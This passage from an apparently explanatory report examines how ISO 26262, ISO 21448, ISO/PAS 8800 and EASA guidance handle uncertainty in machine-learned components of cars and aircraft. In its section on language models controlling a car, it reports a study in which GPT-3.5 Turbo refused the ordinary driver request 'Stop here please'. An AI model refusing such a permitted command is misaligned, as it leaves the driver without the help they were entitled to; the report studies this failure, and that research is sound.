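Consultants disagree about the timetable. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast no release until some time in 2027. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) forecasts publication in the second quarter of 2028, but it puts the draft ballot at the end of 2027, about a year later than the date ISO lists for Part 8.

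UL expected the new edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and to extend an annex on the subject. Such changes would make the counts of applicable methods out of date and help developers, who must now justify each departure from the tables. It is uncertain whether the new edition will include them. In July 2026, Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in neural networks, among the gaps for the committees to address.

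ISO 26262's two classes of failure will probably stay as they are. The draft scope of Part 8 still covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so a network that works as designed and misses a pedestrian would remain outside it. For AI elements, a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), adds a third term, "output insufficiencies", to systematic errors and random hardware errors.

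## What do the newer automotive standards ask about a learned component's uncertainty?

Two newer documents cover a case that ISO 26262 does not, in which a network works as designed but still misses a pedestrian. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), came out in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI, followed in December 2024. Manufacturers use both alongside ISO 26262.

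### Hazards when nothing is broken

Under ISO 21448, a hazard arises when a functional insufficiency coincides with a triggering condition. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, describe a triggering condition as a circumstance in which the insufficiency can lead to hazardous behaviour. For input B, the insufficiency is the network's weakness with crouching people, and the triggering condition is a person crouching beside a parked car. Every car in the fleet always has this weakness, but it does no harm until a car encounters such a person.

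Engineers rate these hazards on ISO 26262's scales for severity and controllability, but they leave out exposure. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2026) shows how leaving out exposure changes the result. Its example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they keep supervising the car. The car is on a similar road near the motorway, misidentifies it as the motorway, and offers the feature.

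They rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2. The digits add up to 6, so ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL and requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 still requires the engineers to assess the hazard's residual risk, because its severity and controllability are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues report that many people assume a component without an ASIL is irrelevant to SOTIF. Their example, though hypothetical, refutes that assumption.

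### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

The residual risk is tolerable if it meets an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles on which a manufacturer can base one:

- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares the new system with the one it replaces.
- Positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks.
- ALARP requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.
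- Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population.

The choice matters because the principles can lead to different conclusions. A system that prevents ten deaths and causes one has a positive risk balance. Under ALARP, the manufacturer would still have to consider whether an affordable change could have prevented that death.

A validation target is a measurable goal for simulation, track tests or road tests that would show the criterion is met. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a criterion of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. A matching target could be 3 million kilometres without an event, because a car that only just met the criterion would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without one. This assumes that events are independent and that the test roads resemble those customers use. Developers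 usually set separate targets for different classes of scenario.

These criteria concern how often cars hurt people or nearly do. A network's uncertainty estimate can support a claim that such events are rare, but it cannot replace counting them.

### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a car may meet by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car would behave hazardously in them.

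| Area | Known to the developer? | Hazardous? | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | An adult crossing an empty street in daylight |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | The ambiguous figure at dusk (input A) |
| 3 | No | Yes | The pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume (input C) |
| 4 | No | No | A new style of coat that nobody tested and the network handles correctly |

The developer has to shrink areas 2 and 3. Adding a thermal camera, or driving more slowly at dusk, could move the ambiguous figure from area 2 to area 1. Area 3 is harder to reduce because the developer first has to discover what it contains, for example through long test drives or randomised simulation. Before release, the developer must argue that the remaining risk from both areas is acceptably low.

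Area 3 of ISO 21448 and epistemic uncertainty both concern missing knowledge, but they overlap only in part, so one can't fully measure the other. A scenario is "unknown" in the standard when the developers don't know about it, whereas an epistemic estimate describes how much a set of trained networks disagree.

If nobody at the company has thought about crouching people, input B, on which the networks disagree, belongs to area 3. A search through recorded drives for high epistemic values would find it, and the developers could then add crouching people to the known hazards and collect more images. The same search would miss the costumed pedestrian, the police officer waving traffic through a red light and the person on the kerb, because the networks do not disagree about them. An epistemic estimate can therefore represent only the part of area 3 in which the object fits an existing category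 and the networks disagree about it.

A high estimate does not prove that a scenario is hazardous either. The networks may disagree about a figure on a poster, in a place where the car would never need to brake. The search produces candidate scenarios, and people have to decide which are hazardous.

The developer can measure how much such a search misses by having reviewers watch a random sample of drives. If the reviewers find 20 hazardous scenarios that nobody had listed, and only 5 of them have high epistemic estimates, the search finds about a quarter of the unlisted scenarios that reviewers can recognise. This check would be more useful to an assessor than the estimates themselves, although it cannot count hazards that the reviewers also overlook.

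### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the car's surroundings. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is broader and also covers, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. The introduction and contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 are free, but the clauses cost 227 Swiss francs.

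Skoglund and colleagues explain that trained models fall under the newer ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional code stays under ISO 26262 even when it belongs to the same AI system. In the pedestrian detector, ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network, and ISO 26262 would cover the faulty line of code that discards a box.

Work begins when engineers assign vehicle-level safety requirements to the AI system. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists identifying AI-specific hazards as a step in the lifecycle, but ISO's introduction excludes hazard analysis from the document's scope and leaves it to vehicle-level work under standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

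Developers then turn the assigned requirements into AI safety requirements that they can test. Abbaspour and colleagues list the inputs to this step, including the definition of the input space, earlier safety analyses and insufficiencies found during operation. Another input is a set of AI safety properties, which are general qualities a safe component should have. One is robustness, which means that performance holds up when the input is disturbed. For the pedestrian detector, robustness could become a limit on how far the detection rate may fall in moderate rain.

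Data have their own lifecycle, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance. Developers also carry out a safety analysis of the data set to find gaps that could make the component unsafe. Abbaspour and colleagues stress the two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the matching data requirements. For example, a requirement to detect wheelchair users would lead to a minimum number of images of them at various distances, and a reviewer could trace that number back to the requirement. This process reduces epistemic uncertainty by filling gaps in the data, but it doesn't measure that uncertainty, and it works only for groups that someone has listed.

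When a test fails, engineers assess the risk and look for the cause, which may lie in the requirements, the data or the design of the model. Skoglund and colleagues note that the AI system may be unable to meet a requirement, perhaps because suitable data are hard to find. In that case, the engineers have to change the surrounding system, for example by restricting the operating conditions or adding a different kind of sensor. After release, the manufacturer monitors the component in the field, and any modified version needs new approval before it goes into cars.

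All this work supports an assurance argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/PAS 8800 to support the idea that a manufacturer must build a coherent argument, not just collect the documents that development produces. It also cites the standard when it distinguishes arguments about the product, such as test results for the detector, from arguments about the process, such as how the company trained its annotators.

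### Uncertainty, calibration and thresholds

The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 shows about three pages on refining safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". Other headings cover "threshold design" and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. ISO's draft of August 2024, which gives more detail on the annexes, lists "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models" among training measures, next to robust learning and transfer learning. That annex is marked "informative", which means it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Separate headings deal with data unlike the training data and with changes in the data over time.

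No heading in either version contains "aleatoric" or "epistemic". The position of the calibration heading suggests that ISO treats uncertainty estimates as one of many measures a developer may choose.

The specification is also unlikely to contain a general threshold for calibration or uncertainty. According to ISO's introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for the document to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk. Papers that apply or discuss the specification, including those by Abbaspour, Skoglund and their colleagues, do not quote a numerical threshold from it. The developer therefore has to choose one and defend it in the assurance argument.

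There are good reasons to let manufacturers choose their own calibration limits. A limit that suits an engine controller may be far too loose for a pedestrian detector, and a fixed number might soon be out of date. But two manufacturers can then choose very different limits, and an assessor has no common benchmark for comparing them.

Werling and colleagues identify another gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates and other targets for the AI component. They argue that those two standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 systems, in which the driver may look away but must take over on request. A developer could then follow the whole lifecycle without knowing how many pedestrians the detector is allowed to miss. Werling and colleagues have an interest in stressing the gap because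 they propose their own framework to fill it, but a worked example from Qualcomm shows the same difficulty.

### Thresholds in a worked example

Abbaspour and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the software that decides whether the hands-off feature is inside its ODD. They derive nine requirements, two of which use a confidence score:

- The software must compute its confidence that the car is inside the ODD at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow the car within 100 milliseconds.
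- If the combined confidence from the satellite positioning, camera and radar stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the system must limit the car's speed and ask the driver to take control.

These numbers come from the authors, who present the example as a proof of concept. It shows how a developer can turn a general aim into something testable, and how easily a threshold can look more meaningful than it is.

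The nine requirements do not include calibration of the score. If the score were calibrated, 0.81 would mean a 19% chance that the car is outside the ODD, and the feature would stay on. Another requirement allows no more than one false classification in ten hours, which is one in 180,000 at five classifications a second. It also sets a minimum accuracy of 99%, which would allow 1,800 errors over the same period. An engineer would have to resolve these differences before using any of the figures as a target.

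If tests show too much risk, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest raising the threshold, for instance from 0.80 to 0.85. This would help with errors made at scores between those values, but not in the case they began with if the software is confident that the car is on the motorway. It would probably also cause more unnecessary alerts.

### A battery estimator

Skoglund and colleagues chose a simpler component for their case study, a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. They focused on estimates that are too low, because these can lead to overcharging and, at worst, to the battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment. The component has no cameras or similar sensors, so they combined ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 and left out ISO 21448.

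Their design, which they call a safety cage, surrounds the network with a simpler conventional monitor that can block its output. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262, while the network falls under ISO/PAS 8800. The researchers add that the network's training data must be good enough and representative, and must remain valid as operating conditions change. Both concerns are about epistemic uncertainty, which the study handles through assessment and monitoring in service, without quantifying it.

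To test robustness, the researchers took an existing network that estimates charge from 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature. They fixed single bits of the input data at 0 or 1, as a damaged sensor or memory might, and compared the estimates with those from intact data. Errors in voltage affected the estimates most, followed by errors in current and then temperature. Fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, yet the altered temperature data changed the estimates least, so larger input errors did not always cause larger changes in the estimates.

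A simple range check would catch some of these faults, because every input to the network should lie between 0 and 1. If the eleventh bit of the number 0.4 sticks at 1, for example, the computer reads 1.6, which is out of range. But if one of the highest exponent bits sticks at 0, the value becomes almost zero, which is still in range. The monitor would then need another check, such as whether a voltage that low is physically plausible.

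The study shows how to divide the work between the documents but provides less evidence that the finished component would be safe. The researchers measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the results do not show how often a fault makes the estimate too low. The network was trained only on discharge cycles, although the hazard arises during charging. The researchers left evaluating the monitor to future work. They also did not test whether an uncertainty estimate would rise when the inputs were corrupted, which would have been a useful comparison with the range check.

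### Language models that control a car

ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods, but its lifecycle assumes that developers can influence the training data. That is often untrue for large language models, which Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examine in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. A carmaker that buys access to a closed general-purpose model has no control over the model's data or training, so it cannot trace a safety requirement to a data requirement.

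The specification includes value alignment among its concerns, defining it as behaviour in line with human values and the system's expected purpose. It suggests methods such as adversarial testing, value specification and reward modelling. Feakins and colleagues interpret value specification as written instructions to the model, which would still need testing in the safety-critical context where they are used. Reward modelling changes the model through further training, which is expensive and usually controlled by the company that built the model.

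They tested four models on 30 commands each in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's spoken command, passes it to a language model, and turns the answer into a command for the vehicle.

| Model | Mean delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 60.0% |
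| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 (language model only) | 105.1 | 63.3% |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 64 metres in 4.6 seconds. Feakins and colleagues treat delay as a performance limit under ISO 21448 and conclude that these models are too slow for real-time control. Faster models could change that conclusion. The agreement figures are harder to interpret because the keyword rules are sometimes wrong. For example, the rules select a change to the left lane in response to "Please speed up".

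In two of the errors, the system acted on a bad transcript. In one run, the transcription software returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model ordered a lane change to the left. In another, the software turned an English request into a sentence in Welsh, and the system still issued a command. An empty transcript gives the model no information about what the driver wants, but the system converts the model's output into a single action anyway. A check on the quality of the transcript would have stopped both commands. It would not have prevented another error, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the request "Stop here please".

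Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that thirty commands per model are too few to estimate how often these failures occur. Even so, the results show that a safety argument for such a system would have to address these failures, and that the short passages on value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800 give a carmaker little help with them.

### Related documents and the next edition

ISO/PAS 8800 draws on a report for all industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. The report classifies an AI function by usage level, which reflects the task it performs, and by technology class, which reflects how far existing safety standards can be applied to it. For Class I, standards such as ISO 26262 are sufficient. The technology classes sort components by whether established methods work for them, which is more practical for an assessor than sorting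 them by whether their uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's ideas on safety properties, testing and redundancy but does not use its classes.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC therefore began work on a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists TR 5469 alongside ISO/IEC 5259, a separate series on data quality, parts of which were still under development. A developer who wants detailed guidance on data may need that series as well.

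ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, according to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800. A company developing a self-driving car would use the two documents together.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first in a planned series of full international standards. Part 1 will set the series' vocabulary, so it would be the natural place to define terms such as "uncertainty" and "confidence". Its initial scope refers only to "AI errors", whereas ISO/PAS 8800:2024 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The project is at an early stage, and its scope and terms could change.

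### What the law requires

Following these documents does not by itself allow a manufacturer to sell a car. Loba and colleagues recommend that a manufacturer argue separately that it has followed the standards and that it has complied with the law.

In Europe and many other countries, type approval relies on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-like roads and the driver may look away. The car must, for example, avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it. The approval authority also examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and safety management processes. The regulation does not set a calibration limit for a neural network or require the manufacturer to divide the network's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

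EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. This criterion applies to the whole vehicle, so the manufacturer still has to work out what it implies for the pedestrian detector.

The UN has also developed an assessment method that combines simulation, track tests and road tests with audits and monitoring in service. Skoglund and colleagues recommend this kind of mixed evidence for AI components. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations planned to adopt a general regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. A new UN regulation takes about six months or longer to enter into force, so in October 2026 manufacturers still depend on Regulation No. 157 for UN approval of cars that let the driver look away. The general regulation would rely heavily on the manufacturer's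 safety argument, which would give approval authorities legal grounds to question any uncertainty estimate used as evidence in that argument.

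## How do aviation rules use the division?

EASA defines epistemic and "aleatory" uncertainty in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. It asks developers to sort the sources of uncertainty in a learned component into these two classes. Aircraft developers meet the division more directly than carmakers do, since no heading in ISO/PAS 8800 contains either word. EASA asks for different work on each class because of older aviation rules about how improbable a failure must be and how carefully engineers must develop software.

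### Severity, probability and rigour

Large aeroplanes in Europe must meet EASA's certification specifications for their class, CS-25. Paragraph CS-25.1309, which covers equipment and systems, requires more severe failure conditions to be less likely. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, whatever combination of faults produces it. One example is an aircraft following a wrong runway position on final approach.

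| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ | D |
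| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The figure for catastrophic conditions comes from accident records. EASA's guidance on CS-25.1309 starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, roughly a tenth of which were caused by failures of aircraft systems. That gives one per 10 million hours for all systems together. The guidance assumes that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, a number it describes as arbitrary, and divides the total equally among them, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so a given catastrophic condition occurring at this rate has about a 9% chance of ever happening in the fleet. CS-25.1309 also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that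 failure is.

The DALs in the last column come from ARP4754B, a guideline from the engineering body SAE International on developing aircraft systems. Engineers assign a level to each function and then to the hardware and software items that carry it out. They may lower an item's level if a catastrophe would require errors in two independent items. They usually assign either DAL A to one item and C or above to the other, or B to both. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on parts of the guideline that users found unclear.

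For software, the DAL determines how many DO-178C objectives a developer must meet: 71 at DAL A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Most concern the link between requirements, code and tests. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes this traceability as the foundation of software certification in aviation. At DAL C, for example, the tests must run every statement in the program. This is demanding for ordinary software but reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The network carries out the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph of a runway would run nearly all of its statements.

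DO-178C explicitly rules out using a software level as if it were a hardware failure rate, even when the software meets the objectives for that level. EASA's reasoning is that only hardware fails at random, and that recognised development methods provide adequate confidence that the risk of a software error has been reduced. The probability calculation for a digital function therefore usually includes only the reliability of its inputs and of the hardware that runs the code. Engineers treat development errors separately, as possible common causes of failure in several items at once.

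If engineers applied this logic unchanged to the runway detector, the calculation would include a broken camera and a failed chip, but not the network's tendency to misplace snow-covered runways. In its concept paper, EASA instead asks developers to list the ways a learned component can fail and, where the safety assessment needs numbers, to estimate conservatively how probable each one is. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

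### Classifying the sources

For EASA, epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has not seen data that adequately cover the ODD, or when the definition of the ODD needs refining or completing. Aleatoric uncertainty is "the intrinsic randomness in the data", which can come from sensor noise, noisy labels or errors in collecting the data.

The concept paper pairs its objectives with anticipated means of compliance, methods that EASA expects to accept. Under one of these, MOC-SA-01-4, developers list the sources of uncertainty that affect the learned component and classify each as aleatoric or epistemic. The table applies EASA's definitions to the runway detector.

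| Source of uncertainty | EASA's class |
|---|---|
| Haze and pixel noise blur the runway edges | Aleatoric |
| Annotators mark the edges a few pixels off, in random directions | Aleatoric |
| The camera's clock runs 0.1 seconds behind the satellite receiver's, so every recorded position is wrong | Aleatoric |
| The ODD includes snow, but the training set has no snow-covered runways | Epistemic |
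| The ODD has no parameter for runways with temporary markings | Epistemic |

MOC-SA-01-4 classifies sources of uncertainty, not individual predictions. An engineer could fill in its table before anyone trained a network, without an ensemble or the entropy formula. The experimental evidence that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate therefore doesn't count against it.

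The older problem that the classification depends on the model and the modeller applies here. EASA cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen but describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness intrinsic to the data. Yet a developer can easily reduce two of EASA's own examples, labelling errors and unsynchronised clocks, by having three people label each image and by synchronising the clocks. Gruber and colleagues class the bias from wrong labels as epistemic because it can be reduced.

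EASA's choice is useful in practice because a developer who finds noisy labels cannot dismiss them as a problem that more data will cure. But it puts random and constant errors in the same aleatoric class, although they affect tests in opposite ways. Suppose random labelling errors have a variance of 16 square pixels and the network's own errors have a variance of 9. Testing against those labels gives a variance of 25, which makes the network look worse than it is, the safer mistake. The clock error instead makes the network look better than it is. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, a constant delay of 0.1 seconds shifts every recorded position by 7 metres along the flight path. The network learns the shift, and the test labels contain it too, so the test does not reveal it. Because the two classes do not separate random errors from constant ones, an assessor should ask which kind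 each data collection error on the list is.

Counting an incomplete ODD as epistemic uncertainty also stretches the term. If nobody on the project has thought of temporary markings, Gansch and Adee would call the uncertainty ontological. EASA has no such category. Its definition of epistemic uncertainty covers the gap only once someone has noticed that the ODD "needs to be refined or completed", and until then engineers cannot list the gap as a source of uncertainty.

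The examples also leave out errors caused by the network's own limits. A network too simple to follow curved runway edges would make errors even without noise or missing data. EASA lists the trade-off between a model's bias and its variance among the challenges its guidance addresses, so learning assurance presumably covers these errors, but the two definitions do not place them there.

### Aleatoric uncertainty in the safety assessment

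Under MOC-SA-01-5, once the list is classified, developers should reduce aleatoric uncertainty as far as is practical and assess what remains at the level of the whole system. If the assessment uses numbers, they should account for aleatoric uncertainty "in a way that does not compromise safety".

Pixel noise shows why EASA wants the assessment done at system level. Suppose the detector's error in locating a runway edge is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and that at a certain distance one pixel corresponds to 0.25 metres on the runway. The standard deviation is then 0.75 metres, and the error exceeds 3 metres in about 1 image in 16,000. If haze doubles the standard deviation, the error exceeds 3 metres in about 1 image in 22. The danger depends on things outside the network, such as how the aircraft combines successive images and whether a satellite receiver provides a second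 position. A developer who used the average noise over all weather would understate the risk in haze, when the crew depends most on the system.

EASA points out that uncertainty in safety-critical systems is not new, because engineers often lack precise failure rates for hardware components. Its guidance on CS-25.1309 requires them to allow for that uncertainty conservatively. If a component has failed 5 times in 10 million hours, the best estimate of its failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A cautious analyst might instead use the upper 95% confidence limit, which is about twice as high.

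Uncertainty about this failure rate is epistemic in Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's terms, because more operating hours would reduce it. EASA took a rule that engineers developed for missing knowledge about hardware and applied it to aleatoric uncertainty in learned components. The rule makes sense there too, because noise levels are also estimates. It would make at least as much sense for epistemic uncertainty, which MOC-SA-01-5 leaves out of the calculation.

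### Process evidence for epistemic uncertainty

For epistemic uncertainty, MOC-SA-01-5 refers developers to the learning assurance objectives, which cover how they specify, collect and check data, train the model and verify the result. Developers meet these objectives with documents, analyses and tests. Neither of the two clauses on uncertainty requires an epistemic estimate, such as the variance of an ensemble or the mutual information.

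EASA's approach resembles the way DO-178C treats software errors. Engineers rely on a rigorous development process instead of estimating a probability of failure for the software, and they account for whatever they regard as chance in the safety assessment. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty do not correspond to random and systematic failures in ISO 26262, but EASA divides the work in a similar way. It assigns the two kinds of uncertainty source to two groups of activities that aviation engineers already know, without claiming that aleatoric errors are random failures.

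Coverage of the ODD is central to epistemic uncertainty. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that objectives such as DM-08 and LM-16 call for representative data and for verification that is complete across every dimension of the ODD. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into small boxes, called hypercubes, and checking the amount of data and the stability of the model's output in each one. With six parameters, such as distance, height and visibility, and ten intervals for each, the runway detector's ODD has a million boxes. With ten parameters it would have 10 billion, and many would be empty even with a very large data set.

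Checking for empty boxes won't reveal a parameter that is missing from the ODD. If the ODD omits temporary markings, the developer could fill all million boxes and still have no image of a runway with them. Complete coverage is evidence only about the listed parameters, so EASA's two examples of epistemic uncertainty need different remedies. More data can fill the boxes, but only someone who studies how airports operate or reads incident reports is likely to notice a missing parameter.

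The developer must also show that the model will work on inputs it has not seen. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists what EASA expects here:

- measurable limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data
- verification against a formal specification
- evidence of stable and robust behaviour throughout the ODD, including rare cases

It adds that statistical testing alone cannot meet these expectations, since no finite test set proves correctness for every possible input. One alternative is formal verification, in which a program either finds an input that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. Researchers built the solver Reluplex for this purpose and used it to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding.

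Those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and the properties are easy to write down. For example, the system must not advise "no action" when a collision is close. A camera image of 640 by 480 pixels gives a network 307,200 inputs, and nobody can write a formula that defines which images show a runway. The method that would remove epistemic uncertainty most completely is therefore hardest to use on components that process images, which cause most of that uncertainty.

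*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025), another study from the German Aerospace Center, reports that other researchers accept the general process but argue that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and others not at all. If they are right, a developer could complete every feasible activity and still have an unknown amount of epistemic uncertainty left.

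EASA does use one number for epistemic uncertainty, the generalisation gap. This is the difference between a model's error on the data used to develop it and its expected error on new data from the same source, and it arises because the developer had only a finite sample. EASA wants developers to bound this gap and build a corresponding margin into their performance requirements, as one step in deriving failure probabilities from performance metrics. But EASA warns that such errors are averages. If 1% of approaches are to snow-covered runways and the detector fails on all of them while failing on 0.1% of the rest, its average error rate is still only about 1.1%. The gap also gives the crew no warning on an approach where the detector fails.

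There are good reasons to leave epistemic estimates out of the requirements. In the experiments described earlier, these estimates depended on the chosen method and could be zero for the inputs that should worry a developer. Requiring them might give assessors false confidence. EASA does allow their voluntary use, noting that a learned component may be able to estimate the uncertainty of its outputs, and that a monitoring function could use these estimates and contribute to the safety case. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a developer of camera-based landing systems, has a section on validating such estimates.

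The case against relying on process evidence is that nobody yet knows how well learning assurance works. Engineers trust DO-178C without a failure rate partly because software developed under it and its predecessors has flown for decades with few serious errors. Learning assurance has no comparable record, so even if a developer shows that the data meet every written requirement, there is little experience from which to judge how often such a network fails in service.

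EASA addresses this partly through monitoring after certification. In objectives SA-02 and SA-03, it asks developers to decide in advance which data the aircraft will record, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their design assumptions still hold. An airline could find, for instance, that 3% of approaches take place in light conditions that the developer had expected in only 0.1%. Monitoring is also the most likely way to discover a parameter that the ODD omits, but it works only if someone investigates the unusual cases, and the first of these may be an incident.

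### Which functions may use a learned component

EASA also limits the harm learned components could cause by initially accepting only those that contain no items at DAL A or B. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience with the guidance and that no one has yet worked out means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limit when it has more experience with machine learning.

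Whether EASA would accept the runway detector depends on how the aircraft uses its output. If the pilots can see the runway and the detector only adds a marker to their display, engineers might rate a wrong position as major, which requires DAL C and is allowed. If the aircraft lands itself in fog with the detector as its only reference, a wrong position could be catastrophic. That would require DAL A, so EASA would not accept the design.

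A developer cannot get round the limit by having two networks at DAL C check each other. ARP4754B normally allows two independent items at DAL B to protect against a catastrophe, but EASA rules out DAL B for a learned component and also forbids lowering the level of items inside one. The remaining option seems to be pairing a learned component at DAL C with an independent conventional system at DAL A, such as a radio landing aid. The safety case would then depend mostly on the conventional system, and the aircraft could land only where that system is available.

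EASA also asks for evidence that redundancy works as the developer expects, such as a check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. Two networks trained on the same images would probably fail this check.

Besides the DAL, EASA assigns every application an AI level based on how much authority the human keeps. A detector that only improves the information on the pilots' display is Level 1A. A system that decides at a set height whether to land or go around, but that the pilot can override at any time, is Level 2A. If the level is unclear, the developer should assume the higher one. The DAL and the AI level together determine which objectives apply and how strictly. Giving the system more authority may therefore add objectives, even if the network and its uncertainties have not changed.

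### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA can refer to concept papers in a certification project, even though they are not rules. It does so through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and the applicant will settle an unusual question. EASA is now preparing binding rules, and on 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, whose Article 108 amends the EU's basic regulation on aviation safety.

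The relevant part of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It does not mention aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, so EU law does not oblige EASA to keep the division. In the terms of reference for the rulemaking, EASA names Issue 2 of the concept paper as the basis, which gives some reason to expect that EASA will keep the classification. But the terms also cover air traffic control, aerodromes, drones and crew licensing, and a clause about sensor noise and labels might move into guidance material because the regulation has to suit all of these areas. EASA's published summaries of the proposal do not mention the two classes.

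Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI across all sectors of aviation and says its requirements do not depend on a particular technology. It reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems. This concern is closer to explainability than to uncertainty estimates, though a crew that cannot tell why a runway marker has moved also cannot judge how much to trust it.

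The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual domains. Until then, a manufacturer cannot know which parts of the framework the designer of a runway detector will have to follow.

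In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, in which people supervise from a distance or not at all. It also extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts, and to reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA does not say in its announcement whether the treatment of uncertainty changes, and Issue 2 remains the latest final version.

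The wider scope would at least make the definitions harder to apply. A component trained by reinforcement in a simulator has no human labels, so noisy labels are no longer a useful example. Its main uncertainty may be the difference between the simulator and real flight. This is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, but simulating more flights would not reduce it. In symbolic AI, a wrong rule in the knowledge base is neither randomness in data nor a gap in ODD coverage.

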